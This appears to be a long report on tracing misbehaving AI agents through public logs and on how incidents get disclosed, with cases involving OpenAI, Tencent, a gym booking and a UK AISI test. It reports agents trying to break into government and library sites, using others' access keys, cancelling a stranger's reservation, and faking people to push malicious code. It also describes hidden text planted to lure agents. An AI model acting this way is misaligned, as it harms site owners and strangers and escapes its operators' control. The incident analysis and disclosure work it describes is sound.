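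Obscure facts are better than names for tracing an agent. Few people who look up cancer statistics would discuss the same Iowa figures on an anonymous text-sharing site in the same weeks. Timing can also be strong evidence, particularly when activity on two sites stops on the same day. Names became much less useful after Von Arx and colleagues published them, because anyone could then copy them as a joke. A post from June is therefore better evidence than a similar one from late September.

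Searching for resemblances also finds only agents that resemble the known ones. It would miss an agent that used an ordinary name or left nothing in public, so the count of 14 sites is very weak evidence of how many agents there were. Because a volunteer's agent is tasked with finding something, it may also return pages that only discuss the wiki or report a vague similarity as a match, so people have to check the results by hand.

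### What a scanning service recorded

Transluce, a small research organization, looked for agents in the records of urlquery.net, a free security service that visits web addresses people submit and reports whether they look dangerous. The service publishes many of these reports, so a request made through it can leave a permanent record. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access.

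They are confident that this had begun by 6 March, more than two months before the first post on the German wiki. On that day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one approach after another as each failed. From mid-April there were thousands of requests, many for the same sources that the wiki's agents used. These requests collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Bursts of requests from November 2025, for theme park figures and Thai government data, are weaker evidence because they are less sophisticated and may come from different agents.

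Cable and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned the behavior over one or more training runs, starting with simple lookups in November and ending with attempted hacking in May. They say the evidence doesn't prove this. A public log would look much the same if OpenAI had switched to a more capable model or set harder questions.

On three occasions, agents whose tasks had nothing to do with security tried to break into a source of public data after ordinary requests had failed. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The agents made only a few attempts at each, and none appears to have worked. Jha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in controlled tests, where agents mostly misbehaved after an everyday error, and the logs show that it also happens on real websites.

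A week later *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by a largely overlapping group, added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a U.S. Department of Education site, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. That averages about 2.3 requests per second over the whole day, more than twice the rate recommended in recent scanning guidelines. The agents seem to have been answering a single question from a public benchmark, about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment.

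More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fit the benchmark question. The match is stronger evidence of what the agents were doing than of who ran them, since anyone can download the benchmark or write "oai". But together with the timing and the methods, it makes OpenAI the most likely source.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed finds

Transluce published its first report on 23 September. On the same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company apologized six days later and conceded it should have done more to notify the government promptly. In the most serious breach, in June, agents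 entered a Medicare data portal that held private information, but they did not reach individuals' medical records.

The status of the main finds differs a good deal:

| Find | Evidence about the operator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Names, server logs, visits from OpenAI addresses | OpenAI acknowledged it |
| Chemistry wiki, text-sharing sites and other small sites | Similar names, phrases and tasks | OpenAI had not acknowledged them by mid-September |
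| Australian health statistics site | Same targets, tactics and timing as on the wiki | OpenAI acknowledged breaching Australian government sites, probably including this one |
| U.S. Department of Education | "oai" labels, timing and methods | The department saw no effect on its services |
| Library and Archives Canada | Similar tactics only | Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute it to OpenAI |

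In the Canadian case, 13 of 899 requests contained some form of attack, apparently to get divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers were right not to blame OpenAI for this, even though everything else that had come out by then would have made it easy to do so.

The Australian announcement also showed a weakness in the method. Transluce's records contained only failed attempts, while the government knew of a successful breach. Public logs record what an agent did through one service, so they miss a break-in by another route. The security company Asymmetric Security investigated the same events for 48 hours using only public data. Its *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had reached staging environments. It could not rule out access to sensitive data from public information, because some records were erased or out of reach. A volunteer's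 failure to find signs of harm in a public log is therefore only weak evidence that no harm occurred.

### A fleet on Tencent's servers

In early October a group of researchers joined a weekend hackathon on swarms of agents, co-hosted by AI Digest, which also runs AI Village. The group meant to build tools for analyzing the Hugging Face attack, and one member already had software for sorting urlquery's records. According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) (roughly, "Agents on Tencent Cloud reportedly overstepped, secretly scraping Amap for 11 days"), everyone was surprised when a simple count showed that the most-scanned site on 4 October was Amap, a Chinese map service that belongs to Alibaba.

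The group published a preliminary report that day and the full one ten days later. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) count more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap between 28 September and 8 October. FintecDaily reports over 35,000 requests, perhaps because one attempt can involve many requests, but the researchers' own number is safer to use. They reserve "swarm" for agents that coordinate, and call these agents a "fleet" because they found no evidence of coordination.

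The agents were researching harmless questions, such as which entrance people choose when they use Amap to navigate to a zoo. For Chengdu Zoo, 71% chose the north gate. To find this out, agents tried to get past Amap's protections against automated visitors, used access keys that belonged to others, and probed systems that Alibaba had not opened to the public, but most attempts failed.

Several clues suggested that Tencent was involved. All 17 of the online inboxes that the group could examine, where agents had stored results, came from Tencent Cloud servers. Tencent rents servers to anyone, so this alone proves little. But the agents' direct requests also carried the name of an intermediate server, "hysandbox-ats". In August Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses containing "hysandbox", and "HY" is its prefix for Hunyuan, its family of AI models. An outside customer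 would be unlikely to send traffic through a system with that name. Downing (2026) had already reported the preliminary findings on 7 October in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, which called the company's involvement likely.

Some agents had labeled themselves as Claude. Eicher and colleagues think these labels were probably wrong, and FintecDaily reports that the agents' code looked closer in style to that of Hunyuan or GLM, another Chinese company's model. An agent's label for itself is poor evidence of who made it. This also applies to the German wiki, where half the agents' names pointed to OpenAI, although those names turned out to be correct.

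Tencent responded on 16 October, saying that agents it used to evaluate third-party models had browsed the web in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). This appears to be the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged such an incident. The newspaper Beijing News adds that Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination and was tightening its controls on network access.

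The company also said the activity came from these evaluations and not from Tencent Cloud. It isn't clear whether the company was disputing where the agents ran or only which part of the company was responsible. Either way, the volunteers had identified the right company. The models the agents ran on remain unconfirmed, since Tencent did not name the third parties in its statement.

### Talking to someone else's agents

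Shortly after the preliminary report came out, the researchers saw a message in one of the fleet's inboxes that suggested the agents had read it. They then added a passage to the report that was hidden from human visitors but visible to any agent fetching the page. The passage advertised a service that would look up web data for agents, supposedly by passing their requests to an agent that could operate a computer. The researchers actually ran the service themselves, with help from a Claude agent. They thought it was unlikely to work, but by the next morning they had ten requests.

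In an exchange they published, Eicher and colleagues asked an agent which model it was and whether it was in touch with others. It answered only that it was an automated research agent checking a public fact about a map. They sent it data for three of its questions, then asked for details of the machine it was running on, including a list of active programs. They told it to leave out passwords and other secrets. The agent thanked them, said it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox, and declined to give the rest "for security reasons".

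Eicher and colleagues believe that no outsider had talked to a running fleet before. Their conversations revealed things that logs would not have shown. Agents accepted help from an unknown service they had found in hidden text, and a hostile person could exploit that willingness in the same way. At least one agent refused to describe its machine even after receiving the help it wanted. Agents also disagreed about whether they were taking a benchmark, undergoing some other evaluation or answering a real user.

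The conversations added less to the case against Tencent. One agent named Tencent's sandbox, but only about twelve hours after Downing's article publicized the clue, and it had presumably found the service through a report on its own fleet. It may have been describing its environment or repeating what it had read. Agents that wrongly called themselves Claude are also unreliable sources on their own circumstances.

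The deception seems fairly mild. The researchers misstated who would read the messages, but within ten days they published what they had done, and agents could ignore the offer. The bigger problem is that the agents' operator had not agreed to take part, whereas the people who tricked the agents at the Bau Lab had the operators' cooperation.

The data they sent is harder to defend. If Tencent was grading the agents' answers, outside help made those grades meaningless, and the researchers were giving the agents information that Amap's protections had kept from them. The request for a list of active programs went further. ZMap's developers had told people who scan the internet not to enter protected systems, and asking a program inside such a system to describe it comes uncomfortably close to entering it. The agent refused the request, which prevented the worst outcome.

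The researchers also couldn't control who responded. Their hidden text was on a public page, so if a reader had asked a personal agent to summarize the page, that agent would have received the same offer. A person could also have written to the service posing as an agent, as people did on Moltbook, though a request for the same obscure map data would be some evidence that the sender was genuine.

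Contact may also have changed the fleet's behavior. The agents stopped on 8 October, about a day after the printed exchange, perhaps because they had finished their tasks or because Tencent had read the news and shut them down. FintecDaily reports at least 2,048 recorded queries through 4 October, nearly four fifths of the 2,600, so the main findings about what the agents did hardly depend on anything that happened after they read the report.

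A more cautious approach would have been to post a visible note asking any agent that read it to have its operator get in touch, and to message Tencent directly. This would probably have produced fewer answers, but no one would have supplied data to a test or asked about a stranger's machine. Asking an agent what it is doing seems reasonable when it is already interfering with other people's websites. Investigators who publish their clues while agents are still running should expect the agents to read them.

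## How individuals disclose what they find or cause

The volunteers who found agents on Tencent's servers published their first clues while the agents were still running. People who find a software flaw usually tell whoever can fix it first and publish after an agreed time, a routine called coordinated disclosure. Hobbyists whose agents misbehave could use much of this routine, although security researchers developed it for a different kind of problem.

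### The routine in software security

Suppose someone discovers that a photo app lets anyone download other people's pictures. The usual steps are:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the app, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.
2. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and estimates how long a fix will take.
3. The engineers write and release the fix. The finder keeps quiet in the meantime, because anyone who learned of the flaw could use it.
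4. Both sides publish on an agreed date, so that users know they need to update.

Without a date after which the finder can publish, a company could leave a report unaddressed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days after the report as the usual period of confidentiality. IBM (2025) instead asks finders to wait until at least 30 days after the fix, so a finder could wait indefinitely if the company never fixes the problem.

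If the company doesn't answer, or the two sides can't agree on a disclosure date, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff can contact the company, help negotiate, and publish a notice if the talks fail. They can also coordinate a single disclosure date when one flaw affects many companies' products.

### Why agents fit it badly

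There may be no patch for an agent's behavior. Anthropic could train its next model to be more careful with other people's reservations, and an operator could add a rule to the agent's instructions, but neither would guarantee that the behavior had stopped. Someone who waited for a fix before publishing might therefore never publish. Secrecy is also less important, because knowing that agents sometimes cancel strangers' reservations is of little use to an attacker. Prompt injection is an exception, because a hostile text that works on one agent may work on thousands.

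Several parties may also contribute to an incident. In the gym case, Anthropic trained the model, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote the agent software, Andrew Bird supplied the request and the account, and the booking company left out a permission check. Each could reasonably refer the person reporting the incident to another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that people use Claude through a website, an API and other companies' products such as Cursor. A report that names only Claude is therefore hard to act on.

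An agent's behavior can also be hard to reproduce. The missing check in the photo app would let a download through every time, but in Aikido's mock gym the agent cancelled another user's reservation in only two of ten conversations. At that rate, a company that tried five times would have about a one in three chance of never seeing the failure (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and might close the report as a mistake.

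The most awkward difference is that the person reporting may have caused the harm. Someone who finds a flaw in a photo app expects thanks, or at worst silence, but if their agent has already used the flaw on a stranger, their report is also an admission. The usual disclosure process also has no step for telling that stranger, because normally nobody has been hurt yet.

### The gym booking, worked through

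Bird did part of this well. He tried to reverse the removal at once and had his agent email the booking company about the flaw. But nobody appears to have told the gym member who lost a place. A fuller sequence, which would suit most operators in his position, might have gone like this:

1. **Stop the agent and save the record.** Bird would pause the agent and its scheduled jobs, and cut off its access to the gym. He would then copy the transcript, the soul document and the memory files, and note the exact model and OpenClaw version. He would not ask the agent to repeat the action, since that could cost another member a place.
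2. **Call the gym the same day.** The class was later that week, and the agent could not put the member back on the list, so the gym's staff were the likeliest people to be able to. They would need the class, the time of the cancellation and any reservation number in the transcript. Bird would ask them to explain to the member what had happened.
3. **Write to the booking company.** The message would identify the operation that lacked a check, include the one request that showed this, and say that a real cancellation had resulted. It would ask for an acknowledgment and propose a publication date.
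4. **Report the behavior to Anthropic and OpenClaw's maintainers.** They would need his exact words, including the question about moving up the waitlist, and the steps the agent took. They would not need the other member's details.
5. **Publish in two parts.** An account of what the agent did could appear within days, without naming the gym or the booking company. The technical details would wait for the fix or the deadline.

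The gym comes first because a place in Thursday's class is useless once the class is over, while the booking company can fix a permission check the following week.

Bird should never publish the member's identity or any passwords or access keys in the transcript. He should include the removal and the question that led to it, because readers need both to judge how the agent behaved, and neither would help anyone attack the gym.

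An operator who fears a lawsuit may want a lawyer to read these messages. Legal review is sensible for the public account, but it shouldn't delay the call to the gym, which can be limited to what happened and when, without discussing fault.

### Where a report can go

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a standard report for AI flaws and better ways to get it to everyone concerned. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build such a system. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations.

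They found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw. One of OpenAI's reporting forms had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had 53. They found little evidence that AI companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone who wanted to warn several companies generally had to fill in a separate form for each.

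Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity matters more to an operator who has caused harm than to someone who only finds a problem. The AI Incident Database's page *Andrew Bird* lists him as the "deployer" in the gym incident, and it will probably be among the first things a future employer finds. But it is hard to ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, as Scott Shambaugh's readers discovered when MJ Rathbun's operator came forward without giving a name.

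The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because in some places submitting it even as evidence is illegal. Otherwise, the reporter must give six answers and can give about 30 in all. The reporter can then download the result or send it to any of dozens of companies, coordinators and databases at the same time.

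The form is suitable for accidents because its first question covers harm that has already happened as a routine matter. An operator like Bird could use it for the fourth step and perhaps the third, but it wouldn't reach the gym. Longpre and colleagues have no results yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and the form doesn't legally protect the person who fills it in.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a program that pays for reports of safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). These include harmful actions by its agents, if the harm is plausible and material. If a report describes hostile text that hijacks an agent, the attack must work at least half the time. This rule spares staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes serious problems, such as an attack that works one time in five when thousands of agents read the same web page.

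### Safe harbors and accidents

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who follow stated rules in good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two such promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue and to treat the research as authorized. Under a technical safe harbor, it would agree not to suspend researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a transparent appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew at the time that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research.

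In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep out of other people's data. If a test exposed such data anyway, they would stop, report it and delete every copy. Deletion suits a planned test, but after an accident the transcript may be the only evidence of what the agent did to a stranger, so an operator would do better to store it securely and ask the affected company before deleting anything.

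A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programs for other organizations, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Organizations can adopt it alongside HackerOne's older one for ordinary software. These and similar terms protect researchers better than people who have had an accident:

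| Terms | What they offer | Would they cover an accident like Bird's? |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, ordinary software | No legal action over good-faith security research | No, because access must be "solely" for testing or fixing flaws |
| HackerOne, AI systems | The same for good-faith research on AI | No, because booking a class isn't research |
| IBM | Protection for good-faith research that meets its conditions | No, for the same reason as HackerOne's ordinary terms |
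| GitHub | No legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bug bounty rules | Only for someone taking part in its program |
| OpenAI, safety program | Possible payment for reports of harmful agent actions | It might accept a report about its own agents, but the announcement promises no legal protection |

GitHub's terms come closest to covering accidents caused by agents because they mention accidental violations. But they apply to people who break the program's rules while looking for flaws, so they don't cover someone whose agent was using GitHub for some other task. GitHub alone also decides whether a violation was accidental. HackerOne advises against this and says that a company and a researcher who disagree should look to common practice in the field.

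No company can make promises on behalf of a third party, as GitHub's terms state. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that HackerOne's AI safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. The gym could still have sued Bird even if Anthropic had adopted every safe harbor in the table.

Accidents could have their own safe harbor. American pilots who break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a NASA program within ten days, as long as the act was neither deliberate nor criminal. The aviation authorities waive some penalties and in return learn about mistakes they would never have heard of. A similar scheme for agents would need a regulator's backing, because an agent could affect anyone with a website. It would also have to exclude operators who knew their agent was causing harm and let it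 continue, or it would reward carelessness.

### What the law adds

In the United States, the main risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act also allows lawsuits, but someone suing on this basis must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A lost place in a Pilates class is worth far less than that, but a company can count the costs of investigating an intrusion, which add up quickly.

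In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. It also said that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. The department wanted prosecutors to focus on people who had no authorization and those who knowingly entered parts of a system that were off limits to them.

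Researchers like Aikido's staff, who attacked a gym they had built themselves, have little to fear under this policy. An operator whose agent breaks into something during an errand isn't doing research, so the exemption doesn't apply. The emphasis on knowledge may still give that operator some reassurance until the agent reports what it has done, but an operator who reads the report and lets the agent continue is in a much worse position.

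The policy has limits even for researchers. *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (Krebs On Security, 2022) reports legal experts' warnings that defendants can't rely on it in court and that it offers no protection from civil suits. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries, including Australia, where Bird lives. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that HackerOne meant its AI safe harbor to build on the policy. But the department's announcement is now archived with a notice that it may be outdated, so anyone planning a risky test should first read the department's current manual for prosecutors.

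The position of individuals became less secure in June 2026, when the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The order doesn't make anything newly illegal, and the relevant section is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", but it makes no exception for researchers.

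On 4 August, a federal appeals court sided with the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent Amazon wanted to keep off its site. The judges found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had done so with the agent's help. AI companies welcomed this argument, which moves responsibility toward their customers, who are the operators when the agent is a personal one. But the ruling was preliminary and depended on the agent's requests passing through the user's own computer. The judges left open whether they would rule differently on agents with more autonomy.

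Even if an operator counts as having accessed a system, prosecutors must still show intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would commit a crime, but that it is harder to say whether a crime has occurred when an agent does it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent in such a case. They think prosecutors could argue recklessness against a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to the internet, which hobbyists can also do with an open-weight model.

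The closest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he had expected. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the program had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers, not that he meant to damage them. Unlike Bird, who asked for a gym class, Morris had designed his program to enter other people's machines.

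Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments before a test, because a documented analysis can help defeat a claim of recklessness. An individual could do this in ten minutes by writing down what the agent can reach, what might go wrong and what would stop it, but the note would count against someone who then ignored it.

### A government institute's own incident

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed an incident it had caused. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Staff had given the agents internet access and deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. Agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an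 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then told GitHub, where the agent had submitted the code, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The institute published only after these steps.

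The hour is measured from the alert, but the agents had begun acting outside the test on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. The institute admits that nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. An operator who checks their agent's log every evening could have noticed sooner.

An individual has no security team and can't arrange an independent review like the one the institute has asked the evaluation group METR to carry out. Most hobbyists also can't expect GitHub to help them find and warn everyone affected. They could ask a friend who had no part in the incident to check their account against the transcript, which would catch an omission like the one in Bird's first post.

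The report itself is easier to imitate. It gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures, so readers can see that most runs went as planned. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The institute reports that agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct, so the faulty instruction does not explain the whole incident. The report also leaves open whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, which is more useful than publishing a confession from the agent, as PocketOS's founder did.

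The institute risked less by publishing its report than a hobbyist would have. Its job is to test dangerous models, and finding dangerous behavior helps justify its budget. A hobbyist who published the same report would be admitting that their software had tried to plant malicious code, and would have no employer to vouch for the experiment.

### Publishing at once or waiting

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report on the German wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident immediately and should report future ones faster and in more detail. The events of July support him. Anthropic checked its own records only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had broken into three organizations. Two of the three hadn't noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. If OpenAI had waited 90 days, those two might not have found out until the autumn.

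An early account from a hobbyist could work the same way on a smaller scale, prompting other people running the same agent to check their logs and other gyms to check their waitlists. Bird's post came out in April but omitted the removal, so readers had no reason to look for displaced members.

Waiting to publish is most justified when others could use the details to do harm. If Bird had named the booking company before the company fixed its permission check, any member of a gym that used the software could have emptied a class. Early accounts also tend to contain mistakes, and an operator who publishes the same night may not have read the whole transcript. The people affected should hear from the operator or the gym before they read about themselves in the news.

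The harm from delaying disclosure is easier to overlook. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers who were unsure what they could safely publish often shared their results only with close contacts, so others could neither check the work nor learn from it. Some programs require confidentiality. OpenAI, for example, requires people who test its models for biological risks to sign a non-disclosure agreement. That is reasonable when a finding might help someone make a weapon, but not when it concerns something as minor as a cancelled gym reservation.

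Most of these arguments concern different parts of the same incident, so publishing in two parts would have satisfied both sides. Bird could have called the gym, read the transcript and written an honest account for the first part within a week.

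## Whether guidance for individuals can work

Disclosure begins after an agent has done something wrong, but governments, OpenClaw's maintainers and a few researchers have also published advice that should prevent the wrongdoing. Following it would have prevented some of the best-known incidents. However, most of it protects operators, and the advice that protects strangers requires steady attention, which many operators can't or don't want to give.

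### What the guidance recommends

The day after ABC reported the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended having a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where third-party services or other users might be involved. The notice gives individuals little other advice, though the directorate promised more.

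The notice draws on *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guide is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and some of its recommendations, such as checking agents' reports against several independent monitoring systems, would need a staff. An individual could follow others, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires, using credentials that expire when the job is done, and requiring human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

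The agencies also want people to decide in advance which actions need approval, instead of leaving that to the agent. In the gym case, the agent told Andrew Bird that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", according to the message quoted in Willison (2026). If the decision is left to the agent, one that treats removing someone from a list as a test might never request approval.

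OpenClaw's security guide recommends starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening it as confidence grows. It includes a configuration operators can copy that turns off shell commands, file tools and automation, and it explains a command that checks a setup for weaknesses. According to OpenClaw's index, the security documentation had grown by September to 16 pages and two command references, which is a lot to read for someone who wants help with a calendar.

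Most of the checks look for ways an attacker could get in, such as whether strangers can message the agent or reach its control panel. The restrictive configuration leaves the messaging tools on, so an operator could follow much of this advice and still have an agent that pesters strangers.

Starting small also has a weakness, because a small test may not show how an agent will behave in real use. Summer Yue did roughly what the maintainers recommend when she started with a small test inbox, but the agent's success there was little indication of how it would handle her much bigger real one.

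The fullest advice for ordinary users comes from Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*. They describe seven risks and recommend seven steps:

- Run OpenClaw from a standard user account, preferably on a separate device or virtual machine.
- Install add-ons only from the official store, and scan them first.
- Turn on the sandbox for browsing.
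- Back up important files, and require confirmation before risky actions.
- Keep passwords and access keys out of the chat.
- Pay for the model with prepaid credit, so that it stops when the money runs out.
- Wait three to five days before installing an update, unless it fixes a security flaw.

All seven risks are to the operator or the operator's own network. The researchers also supply an add-on that applies the main settings automatically. Users must download it from the researchers' website, although the guide tells them to install add-ons only from the official store.

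Zheng and colleagues conclude that people without technical training can reduce these risks through simple actions. They may be right, but they report no test with users and leave that to future work. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the guide to half of a group of newcomers and, a month later, running OpenClaw's checking command on everyone's setup. They could then put each agent in a mock gym like Aikido's to see whether safer settings also protect other people.

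### The advice applied to known cases

Five recommendations cover most of what an individual can do. The table estimates what each would have changed if the operator had followed it.

| Advice | Harm it would probably have prevented | Harm it would probably have left |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks only | The deletions in Yue's inbox | The gym removal, MJ Rathbun's article and the DN42 bill |
| Narrow credentials | The PocketOS deletion, the DN42 server rental, Yue's deletions and the damage to Buck Shlegeris's desktop | The gym removal and MJ Rathbun's article |
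| Approval before acting on third parties | The gym removal, MJ Rathbun's article and AI Village's unwanted emails | The PocketOS deletion, Yue's deletions and the damage to Shlegeris's desktop |
| Spending cap | Most of the DN42 bill, if the cap was at Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Everything else |
| Separate machine | None of these cases | All of them |

These are judgments made with hindsight about cases that went wrong. Nobody knows how many incidents the same advice has already prevented.

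Of the measures that restrict what an agent does, keeping to low-risk tasks would have helped least often, because most of the tasks looked harmless, such as booking a class, fixing small bugs and indexing a hobby network. The danger came from what the agents could reach, which an operator can't judge from the task alone.

Narrow credentials would have protected operators best. With read-only access to her mail, Yue's agent could have suggested deletions but not made any. The DN42 operator apparently reached the same conclusion, saying that the next agent would have a restricted AWS key. But an individual can't always get narrow credentials, because the service decides which permissions it offers. Jer Crane's Railway token, for instance, allowed far more than its purpose required.

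Approval is the only one of the five that would have prevented most of the harm to strangers. Bird tried to reverse the removal as soon as he heard about it, so he probably would have refused to allow it. But MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", might well have approved an article without reading it.

That operator had, however, followed the advice about separate machines. The isolated virtual machine and separate accounts protected the operator's personal data, but not Scott Shambaugh. A separate machine is worth having, since it could have saved the family photographs of someone whose agent emptied a whole drive, if the photographs had been on another computer. But it does little to protect other people as long as the agent can send messages and post online.

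### Experimenters who remove supervision on purpose

Bird wanted a Pilates class, and having the agent ask before each booking would hardly have interfered with that. But many experimenters, such as AI Village's staff, want to see what an agent does without supervision. If the directorate tells them to approve and monitor every action, that in effect rules out the experiment, so they will probably ignore the advice.

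It would be more useful to advise experimenters to leave the agent's decisions alone but prevent those decisions from affecting strangers. AI Village's later approval rule does this, as did Hu and colleagues' test, in which the agent only wrote down what it would have done.

Neither method produces a stranger's reply, such as the rejection that set off MJ Rathbun's article. An experimenter could partly reproduce one by setting up a small software project and asking a friend to act as its maintainer and reject the agent's code in Shambaugh's words. The experiment would miss some surprises, because a friend can't react as an annoyed stranger would. That is a real loss to research, but the alternative is to impose the experiment's harms on strangers without asking them.

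### Approval fatigue

People with no wish to experiment also stop supervising their agents, usually because it is tedious. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Others turn off every prompt with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

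If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the operator will see a harmful request about once every 25 days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. After two weeks of reading each request carefully, they will probably have decided that it is a waste of time.

The best evidence about personal agents comes from Ma, Yang and colleagues' *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026). They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026, and used a language model to find and classify first-person accounts. For each of the 73,093 accounts in their main analysis, the model recorded what the writer cared about, such as privacy or cost, and whether the agent had satisfied that concern.

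Writers were satisfied in 67.7% of the posts about how well the agent did its tasks, but in only 29.4% of the 1,914 posts about supervising it. Most posts about supervision were negative, whatever the writer cared about. Some users also kept giving their agents more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for theirs. The evidence for this is a close reading of 240 excerpts, which doesn't measure how many users do it.

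The posts don't show that people dislike every kind of control. Where the writer was discussing approval steps and similar controls, 67.7% were satisfied, by coincidence the same figure as for task results. Ma and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three mechanisms:

- A gate is a limit that the user sets once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human".
- A record lets the user check afterwards what the agent did.
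- A request interrupts the agent's work and needs an answer before it can continue.

Users mainly complained about requests for permission, especially when the agent asked again about something they had already allowed, or asked in a window they couldn't see. A rule that nothing goes out without a person's approval also requires an answer each time. The difference is partly timing, because the user can answer when the work is finished, and there is only one thing to read.

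The study counts posts, and one person may have written many of them. The researchers checked the model's classifications against human judgments on 400 posts, but they had used the same posts to write the classification rules. The study also can't show how much users thought about strangers, because its category for risk covers harm to the user's own data, systems or legal position. The researchers dropped courtesy from the standard list of values they started with because they thought it concerned politeness between people, not delegating work to an agent. MJ Rathbun's article suggests that courtesy and delegation are related.

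Guidance is therefore more likely to work if it asks people to approve a few kinds of action rather than every step. An operator could let the agent read and plan freely, and require approval only when it is about to send a message, publish something or change anything on someone else's website. Under this rule, Bird would have had to approve each booking, perhaps two or three a week, and would have seen the cancellation before it happened.

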